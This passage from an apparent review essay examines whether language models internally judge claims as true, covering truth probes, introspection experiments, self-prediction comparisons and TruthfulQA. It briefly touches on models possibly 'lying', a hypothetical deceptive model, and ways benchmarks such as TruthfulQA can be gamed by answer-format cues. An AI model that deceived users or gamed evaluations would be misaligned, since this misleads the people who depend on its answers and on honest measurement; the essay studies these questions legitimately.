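Unlike the other changes, negation neither raised the perplexity nor lowered the neural-network probe's scores. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes and not from the model's representation. So the hidden states distinguish true negated statements from false ones, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements may not find the distinction.

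Haller and colleagues' broader conclusion, that the truth signal relies on a superficial resemblance to training text, is harder to accept in full. A typo in a name can hide which city a sentence is about, and then even a reader who knows the fact can't judge the sentence. Translation lowered the scores sharply without measurably raising the perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation. The study also didn't test natural paraphrases, because these are hard to generate reliably. Still, the results show that the signal is weaker for some ways of stating a fact than for others, which fits the next-token account better than it fits an ideal judge of content.

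### Separating the judgement from the answer

A model's hidden state just before it gives a verdict may contain both its judgement of a claim and the word it is about to produce. A favourable judgement leads to "Yes" when the question is "Is the proposed answer correct?", but should lead to "No" when the question is "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" A probe trained on the first question may partly rely on the coming word, in which case it will fail on the second question even if the judgement hasn't changed.

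Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, found a way to remove this part. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from four sets, covering trivia, school mathematics, science and general knowledge, and then each judged its own answers under different instructions. To build the probe, the researchers recorded each model's final-layer state just before its verdict in reply to the ordinary question, then subtracted the average state for wrong answers from the average for right ones.

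A made-up example with two-number hidden states shows how the correction works. Let one number stand for the judgement and the other for the coming word:

| Instruction | State for a right answer | State for a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is it correct?" | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| "Is it incorrect?" | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

1. **Build the probe.** Under the ordinary question, the state for a right answer minus the state for a wrong one is w = (2, 4). To score a state, multiply it by w number by number and add the results. A right answer gets 2 + 8 = 10 and a wrong one −10. Under the negated question, the right answer gets 2 − 8 = −6 and the wrong one 6, so the probe ranks them backwards.
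2. **Compare the instructions.** Subtract the two states for the same answer. The difference is (0, 4) for the right answer and (0, −4) for the wrong one. The answer itself was the same both times, so the difference must come from the instruction.
3. **Find the directions in which these differences vary.** Here they vary only in the second number, along the direction (0, 1). This step doesn't require knowing which answers are right.
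4. **Remove that part of the probe.** The part of w along (0, 1) is (0, 4), which leaves w′ = (2, 0). The corrected probe gives the right answer 2 and the wrong one −2 under both questions.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and the differences vary in several directions. Jang and colleagues subtract the average difference, find the main directions with a standard method called singular value decomposition, and keep only those that come out nearly the same in two separate halves of the data. There were usually about eight. With these directions as the columns of a matrix E, the corrected probe is

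w′ = w − EEᵀw,

where Eᵀw measures how far the probe extends along each direction and multiplying by E turns these measurements back into the part to subtract. About half of the original probe's squared length lay in these few directions.

To test the correction fairly, the researchers left out the question "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" when they looked for the directions. They used five ordinary answer formats, such as "True" or "False" and the letters A and B, and negated questions from two other tasks, entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another) and safety (judging whether a response is safe). For the tests on entailment and safety, they took the negated questions from the correctness task instead.

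The table gives AUROCs against the benchmarks' labels. The column for the model's own verdict uses the difference between the scores of the two possible answer words.

| Task and instruction | Model's own verdict | Ordinary probe | Corrected probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness, ordinary question | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Correctness, negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
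| Correctness, "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| Correctness, "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| Entailment, ordinary question | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Entailment, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Safety, ordinary question | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.902 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 |

The corrected probe did nearly as well as one trained directly on the negated correctness question, which scored 0.805. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Jang and colleagues wrote down their predictions before testing a fifth model, Gemma-2-9B. Its ordinary probe fell to 0.545 under negation, while the corrected one stayed at 0.798.

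The averages combine different kinds of failure. On trivia, Qwen2.5-14B judged its answers about equally well under both questions, with AUROCs of 0.855 and 0.853. Its ordinary probe, however, fell to 0.174, apparently because it classified right answers as wrong when the model was correctly preparing to say "No" to them. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's own judgements did get worse, with their AUROC falling from 0.838 to 0.432, but the corrected probe still reached 0.835.

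The disruption appears late in the network. Halfway through the layers, an ordinary probe trained at that depth scored 0.786 on the ordinary question and 0.783 on the negated one. Nine tenths of the way through, the scores were 0.813 and 0.632. So the hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones before the choice of word interferes with the probe.

In some cases, a probe may contradict a model's answer because the model mishandles a negated question and fails to turn its judgement into the right word. That would not be lying, though *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) notes that disagreements between probes and answers had led some researchers to conclude that models "lie". *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) similarly argues that models can encode which of two things causes the other while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it.

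### Whose judgement is it?

Jang and colleagues used no labels to find the directions they removed, but they trained the probe on benchmark labels. The 0.802 result therefore shows that the hidden states contain stable information about which answers the answer key marks as right, but not that the model treats this information as its own judgement.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite and is very accurate. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's tips but don't match his beliefs. Similarly, a probe trained on correct labels can use information in a model to produce accurate verdicts that aren't the model's own.

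Jang and colleagues trained another probe to predict the model's own verdicts on the ordinary question, whether or not those verdicts were right. They then applied it to hidden states recorded under the negated question. The uncorrected version predicted the ordinary verdicts worse than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.35, while the corrected version reached about 0.92.

This matters most where a model contradicts itself, for example by saying "Yes" both when asked whether an answer is correct and when asked whether it is incorrect. In the median case, the two verdicts expressed the same judgement for only 65% of answers, and for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, only 22%. Among the contradictory cases, the corrected probe could still predict the model's verdict on the ordinary question from its hidden state under the negated question, with a median AUROC of 0.95. So the assessment that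 produces the ordinary verdict usually remains in the model's hidden state, even when its answer expresses the opposite judgement.

The causal evidence is weaker. When the researchers pushed hidden states along the ordinary probe's direction, the models' verdicts shifted as expected, with the share of "correct" verdicts rising by 9 percentage points from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other way. But they used the uncorrected direction, which includes the part tied to the next word. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they have separated two kinds of information in the hidden state, not two mechanisms, and that they haven't yet tested whether each kind has its own effect on the output.

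The tests also changed only the instruction, keeping the question and the proposed answer word for word the same. A signal that measured how familiar "Paris" looks after "What is the capital of France?" would be just as stable under these changes, and it would often agree with the answer key. The results therefore count against the idea that a model's judgement is only the likely next word after a particular instruction, but they don't rule out a judgement based on the wording of the claim.

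Haller and colleagues changed the wording of the claims, but they didn't separate the judgement from its expression or check whether each claim's score stayed the same. Researchers could run a stronger test by training the corrected probe on a model's verdicts about plainly worded claims, then applying it to natural paraphrases, including clumsy ones such as the sentence about the forty-fourth president born in the capital of the fiftieth state. If the scores depended on meaning rather than perplexity, that would be good evidence for evaluative access.

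### Four criteria for a belief

We might require more than a stable signal before saying that a model has something like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the representation should usually be right where we expect the model to have true beliefs, such as about the locations of well-known cities. Otherwise, beliefs wouldn't help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled, unambiguous claims, and truth coincides with many other properties in those claims, such as being easy to verify online.

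The tests in this section check for coherence. If a model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. It should also be consistent across combinations of claims, such as two claims joined by "and". Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because a probe that tracked what is true in some fictional world could also be perfectly coherent.

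**Uniformity** requires a model to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on claims about cities also works on claims about plants or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement mainly for practical reasons. A model could represent truth differently in each subject, but then researchers couldn't train a probe on settled questions and use it to find out what the model believes about open ones.

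**Use** means that the model should rely on the representation when choosing its output. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this suggests that it was using the representation. Use is difficult to test because the right change in behaviour depends on the model's goal, and a model with the goal of deceiving would also benefit from true beliefs.

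Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They applied linear probes to the main hidden states and to the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens.

| Criterion | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data find truth directions that are consistent across subjects |
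| Use | Pushing states along the probes' directions reliably changes behaviour |

The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, under some standard philosophical theories such as minimal functionalism, models can have beliefs. Functionalist theories define a mental state by the role it plays, not by what it is made of.

Coherence is the weakest of the four results, but it best distinguishes a judgement of content from a response to wording. The uniformity result also needs careful reading, because the model may handle subjects differently even when a probe trained on many of them finds a direction that separates true from false in each. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a truth signal for simple facts appeared in the early to middle layers. The signal appeared much later for arithmetic and for claims such as "Exactly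 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall and break down when the model has to compute and store intermediate results.

### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a representation could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. This acceptance guides what the lawyer says, fits with the lawyer's other statements and may well be accurate.

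Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A lawyer who accepts a client's story in court, for example, might still refuse to lend the client money. A probe trained on labelled sentences in a single setting can't show this difference. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study how models behave across many kinds of conversation, varying the prompts, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model is given.

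This is a strong objection to calling a truth direction a belief, but a weaker one against evaluative access, because a model that accepted the result only for the length of a conversation would still have compared the claim with what it has stored. However, Jang and colleagues changed the answer format and the polarity of the question, not the stakes or the evidence, so we don't know whether the judgement they isolated would stay the same if, for example, a user insisted it was wrong.

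Behaviour can mislead too: anyone who looked only at Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on the negated trivia question would wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Even consistent behaviour is hard to interpret. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test that counts any option a model chooses as correct, to study consistency separately from errors in reasoning. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models that received it also made more logical errors.

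## Does a model know its own knowledge better than an outside observer could?

A model that predicts its own successes well may just be good at recognizing questions that are hard for everyone. Anyone could guess that it can name the capital of France but not the mayor of some village in 1911.

To rule this out, researchers compare the model with an outside observer, usually another language model. If the first model's hidden states or reports predict its own success better than the observer can, the first model has privileged knowledge. People seem to have such knowledge of some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching how you behave. In an early comparison of this kind between two similar models, Kadavath and colleagues found only a tiny advantage for self-prediction.

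### Models that predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with larger models. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The researchers trained each model on about 10,000 examples to predict which questions it would get right, and separately trained it to predict the other model's results. The predictor was given only the question in one version, and both the question and the answer in another. The table shows the results on about 3,500 new questions.

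| Predictor and target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | AUROC, answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen predicting Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicting Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen predicting Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama predicting Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the predictors saw only the question, they were almost equally accurate whether they were predicting their own correctness or another model's. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they will be right. But accuracy is a poor test of this here. Qwen answers about 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama about 78.3%, so always predicting "right" would have been just as accurate.

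The AUROCs are more informative, and they are consistent with a very small effect. Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's at predicting Qwen's results and 0.006 higher at predicting Llama's. On average, self-prediction had an advantage of about 0.012, almost the same as in Kadavath and colleagues' test. The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models in the study. Differences this small could be noise, and even if real, they would hardly matter in practice.

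When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, probably because Qwen is the stronger model and knows more of the right answers. The pattern was even clearer without special training. Among five smaller models, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model's results. It predicted Gemma3-4B's results with an AUROC of 0.822, while Gemma3-4B predicted its own with an AUROC of 0.587.

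When Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, it judged its own answers better (0.867) than a version trained only on its own record (0.835). The combined version had eight times as many training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the other models' records evidently helped it predict its own mistakes, and much of what it learned must therefore apply to language models generally.

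### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide privileged knowledge, because different models mostly get the same questions right and wrong. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B on factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). The models had no documents to consult, so the factual questions tested knowledge stored in their parameters.

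For each model, the researchers trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe read the model's own hidden state at the last token of the question. The outside probes read the hidden states of other models that had processed the same question. One of these models was an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search and doesn't write answers.

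On the full sets of questions, the models' own probes had no consistent advantage over the best outside probe. Gemma's own probe did slightly better on factual questions. But Gemma's states were usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may simply contain more information about the questions.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. To see why this matters, suppose models A and B answer ten questions, and whether each model will be right can be predicted perfectly from its hidden states. One observer predicts A's results from A's hidden states, and another predicts A's results from B's.

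| Questions | A's result | B's result | Prediction for A from A's states | Prediction for A from B's states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five about famous capitals | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Three about village mayors | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| One about a Chilean vineyard | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| One about a Finnish ski race | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |

The observer who reads B's states gets eight of the ten predictions right, despite knowing nothing about A. Someone who knew only that capitals are famous and mayors obscure would get the same eight. Knowing about A rather than B changes the prediction on only two questions, the vineyard and the ski race. Real hidden states are much noisier than this, so a small advantage on two questions in ten can easily disappear in the total.

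Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions but also tested them on only those where the two models' results differed. If they had trained on these questions alone, an outside probe could have learned to predict the opposite of its own model's result. Each of the three models' own probes now beat the outside probes on all three sets of factual questions, by a statistically significant margin every time. That margin closed about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In mathematics, a model's own probe had no advantage.

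The researchers then added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a model to predict and as another outside observer. The table shows the AUROC of each model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe on the disputed questions, averaged over layers.

| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
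| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The pattern is consistent, but the probes predict very little on these questions. Gemma's advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA closed 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score of 1. That gap was therefore about 0.5, so the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, nearly all the models' own probes in the factual columns scored between 0.48 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. Even at the best layers, they reach only about 0.6.

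The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. In the invented example, the observer who reads B's states does worse than guessing on the disputed questions, because B's success there always means A's failure. The same should happen to a real outside probe, to the extent that the states it reads reveal whether the model they come from succeeds. Ashuach and colleagues point out that the outside probes lose more accuracy on these questions than the own probes do, and take this as evidence of privileged knowledge. But part of the outside probes' loss probably comes from this inverse relationship between the two models' success.

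This doesn't undermine the main finding, because an outside probe can be misled in this way only if its model's states carry information specific to that model. But it means we can't use the size of the advantage to estimate how much better a model could predict its own mistakes in ordinary use. On the full sets of questions, which are closer to ordinary use, the improvement was roughly zero.

### Why facts but not mathematics?

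The advantage on factual questions fits the idea that it comes from retrieving memories. Models trained on different text, or on the same text in a different order, will retain different obscure facts. An outside observer can't tell from the vineyard question alone which models learned the answer. If a model has started to retrieve the answer, its hidden states could contain some trace of this.

The results across layers support this explanation. In the factual tasks, Ashuach and colleagues found almost no advantage in the early layers, which mainly process the wording. The advantage became reliably positive at about layers 10 to 15 and grew towards the later layers. This matches earlier evidence that the middle layers carry information about a subject to the place where the model produces its answer.

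Much of what the probes detect is the model's familiarity with the topic. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the model's states for the reduced text. On the three factual sets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. This familiarity could be partly private to each model, because a name that one model knows well may be new to another.

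In mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which every model can detect. This is plausible, but the timing may matter too. The probes read the model's state at the end of the problem, before it has written any of its solution. At that point, it may not be settled whether the model will make a mistake halfway through a long calculation, so no probe could detect it. Comparing the probes at the end of the written solution would better test whether models have privileged knowledge about their own mathematics.

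### Reporting its own probabilities

Hidden states might contain information about a model that the model can't report when asked. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models can report the probabilities they give to sentences. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and pairs of sentences like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". They measured each model's direct preference as

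log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence).

They also asked the model which of two sentences was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favored one answer over the other.

If a model can report its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. But a somewhat closer match would appear even without self-knowledge, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. The study therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in their random starting weights.

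The models judged grammar well both in their answers and in the probabilities they assigned, but the correlation between the two across sentence pairs never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The result was the same when the models had to choose the better next word in Wikipedia passages, news, nonsense sentences and strings of random words.

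The weak correlation also counts against the simplest form of the next-token account. If a model judged a sentence only by how probable its words are, its answers should have followed those probabilities closely. The researchers left out the easy pairs on which nearly all models agreed, so their analysis may exaggerate the gap between answers and probabilities. Judging grammar also differs from judging facts, so this result is only a hint about how models decide whether a claim is true.

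### Predicting what it will say

Some of the better evidence for privileged knowledge concerns a model's knowledge of its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give in hypothetical situations. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its response would be "u". The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of tasks.

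| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one model being more capable. More examples didn't help the outside observer much, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further. Its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%), although they hadn't trained it on any new predictions.

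Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would say and then reads off the second character. That would count as privileged knowledge in this test, but it would be unsurprising, because two copies of a calculator also agree about what either would display. Song and colleagues object that the study didn't control for how similar the models were. The advantage also disappeared on some tasks. Models couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the main character of a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better (76.5%) than Llama itself (74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?"

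A model can predict its own answer without knowing whether that answer is right. A model that would name Sydney as the capital of Australia can correctly predict that the second letter of its answer will be "y" without knowing that the answer is wrong. Unlike the prediction, the correctness of the answer also depends on facts outside the model. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this difference when they compare their work with research on whether models know what they know.

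More recent studies of behaviour disagree with each other. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's decision about a slightly different patient. Reading the explanation removed 11% to 37% of their errors. A model's own explanation helped more than one by another model that had made the same decision, even if the other model was stronger.

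The two tasks are different enough that both results could be right. A model's explanation may be useful because it mentions features that tend to influence that model's answers, and the model can produce such an explanation without inspecting its hidden states.

### Noticing a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models can report on their internal states. Lindsey added a pattern associated with a concept to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. For example, when Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept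 about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test just by noticing that something is unusual. They repeated the test with open models and added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models from the original study, which may have been better at this.

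In another version of the test, the model has to identify where the change occurred. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the hidden states for one of nine sentences. The finished base version of OLMo 3 32B identified the altered sentence 90% of the time in the best setting. But even in a network with random weights, a simple probe could find the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. So the change leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model could learn to report that trace without being able to report anything else about itself.

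None of these tests involves knowledge of facts, but Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that does. Its prompts contradict a fact the model has stored, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model has to choose one of three categories to report how strongly its hidden states favour the stored answer or the one in the prompt. Llama 3 70B got 46% of these reports right for the stored answer, and Gemma 3 27B got 48%.

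Classifiers that received only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50% and 57%. They probably used something like how common each name is, because a model's answers about well-known facts tend to be harder to change. A model could therefore do this well without any access to its own hidden states, though the models may not have used the same cue, since they saw only 30 examples and the classifiers could learn from hundreds.

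### Judging a claim without self-knowledge

A model doesn't need privileged knowledge to judge a claim by what it knows. It has to compare the claim with a stored fact, but it doesn't have to represent that it has stored one. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about a model that decides whether a text is positive or negative. The model uses its hidden states, as it does for every task, but nobody would call this introspection.

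Suppose two models had learned exactly the same facts and checked every claim perfectly against them. Each could predict all of the other's verdicts and mistakes, so neither would have privileged knowledge, even though both had evaluative access. When one model predicts another's success as accurately as it predicts its own, the most likely reason is that they know similar things. Such a result would be evidence against evaluative access only if the observer lacked the relevant facts and had to rely on the wording alone. Large language models are poor observers for this test because they have read about the same subjects.

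A model can also use information well before it can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for invented customers with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise of a washing machine. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the preferences it stated as numbers had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. The correlation between its stated preferences and its choices later rose to 0.83, although it was trained only on choices.

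## Does a model judge a claim by what it knows, or by what people say?

A model learns its facts from what people have written, so its knowledge agrees with common opinion on most claims. The two differ when many people repeat an error and fewer correct it. A model that gets such a claim wrong may still be relying on what it learned, if it learned the popular belief.

### Questions that tempt people to repeat a mistake

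*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror." The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Joshi and colleagues later used the same questions with Alpaca.

The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family.

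The next-token account predicts this. Lin and colleagues distinguish errors that better prediction should fix from errors that it should make more common. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough. Better prediction should make the mirror answer more common, because people do write it. Suppose 60% of the texts that answer this question give the superstition and 40% say that you will just have broken glass. A model that has learned these shares gives the superstition a probability of 0.6, and under greedy decoding, which the researchers used, it states the superstition every time. A smaller model that has learned neither answer may only repeat part of the question.

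An answer counts as truthful on this test if it asserts nothing false, so uninformative answers such as "No comment" score well. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. Smaller models may look more truthful partly because their answers are less informative. But larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where models only assigned probabilities to given answers.

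The choice of questions also lowered GPT-3's score. For about half of the set, the researchers tested their questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. They didn't do this with another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, but its larger models also did worse than its smaller ones.

Two further checks suggest that the form of the questions wasn't the problem. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. When they paraphrased the original questions, the scores hardly changed.

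The paraphrase result is some evidence against the claim that a model's answers depend only on wording. The unchanged average doesn't prove that each answer stayed the same, but we would expect it if the model had stored what people say about broken mirrors and used that however the question was phrased.

### What changed after 2021

The trend has since reversed, and larger base models no longer seem to do worse than smaller ones. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) asked newer models to choose between one true and one false answer to each question. They judged that the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to human level, although they had no human score for this version.

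Post-training accounts for a substantial part of the improvement, though the update doesn't quantify it. Base models still score well below chat models that match them on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. If the two kinds of model know about the same amount, the difference must come from how they use what they know. Joshi and colleagues' gain from fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers also supports this.

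So a base model that repeats the superstition may also have stored the correction. Such a model would resemble the imagined predictor that had worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease but didn't state it. But a supporter of the next-token account can reply that post-training only changes whose writing the model imitates.

Newer models have probably improved further, but their scores would be hard to interpret. The questions have been public since 2021, and *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* mentions that developers may aim for good results on these or similar questions during post-training. A model could have learned that the misconceptions in these questions are false and still accept less famous ones.

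### Scoring well by denying things

A system can also do well on TruthfulQA without knowing any of the facts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the questions hidden. Several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so the odd one out was a good guess.

This is why Lin, Chua and Evans made the new version with only two answers. They found that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old one, and concluded that models hadn't been exploiting the flaw much. The higher scores are fairly weak evidence for this, because guessing gives 50% with two options and only about 20% with five. They also found that models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, which is better evidence.

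The new version has a similar weakness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues found in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) that the word "no" appears in 195 of the new version's true answers and 49 of its false ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. The researchers also trained a classifier on six simple features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations and hedges. It labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions.

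Negation often marks the true answer here, because the truth about a misconception is often that something won't happen. A model could therefore score well through a general tendency to deny things, as Alpaca may partly have done. To address this, Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that helped their classifier most, until 476 of the 790 remained and its accuracy had fallen to 52.2%. They found that 14 open models ranked similarly on the remaining questions and the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915. The tendency therefore doesn't explain most of the differences between these models, though it could still have raised all their scores.

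The cue can mislead probes more seriously. The researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer contained the negation and hedging and the true answer was short and plain. For Llama 3.2 3B, a probe trained on all of TruthfulQA chose the true answer in 27% of these pairs, and one trained on the 476 remaining questions did so in 45%. For SmolLM2 1.7B, the same change in training raised the figure from 43% to 63%. A probe trained on popular misconceptions can evidently learn to recognize denials, which researchers could easily mistake for recognizing truth.

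### Checking other people's claims

TruthfulQA covers a narrow kind of claim. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can judge claims in general without consulting documents. They used nine datasets containing 52,668 claims, some written by people, some produced from simple templates, and the rest generated by several language models.

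The researchers compared 18 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. One method uses the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Another gives the model ten solved examples, then asks for a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers' own method, INTRA, trains probes on the model's middle-layer states at every token of the claim and combines the probes' scores. They trained it only on claims from PopQA, a question set about well-known and obscure people and things, so the other eight sets test how well it transfers.

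The table gives AUROCs for Llama and, for comparison, for Llama with web search results in the prompt and for GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, without search results.

| Claims | Sentence probability | Llama's verdict | INTRA | Llama's verdict with search | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities and their countries | 0.958 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Companies | 0.749 | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.923 |
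| Facts with one detail replaced | 0.701 | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.743 | 0.908 |
| General claims written by GPT-3 | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.733 | 0.803 |
| Popular topics, from long answers | 0.699 | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.727 | 0.870 |
| Rare topics, from long answers | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.710 | 0.818 |
| PopQA | 0.782 | 0.728 | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.847 |
| Claims that human fact-checkers examined | 0.674 | 0.629 | 0.667 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
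| Claims in 25 languages | 0.535 | 0.519 | 0.571 | 0.733 | 0.628 |
| Average | 0.716 | 0.747 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.840 |

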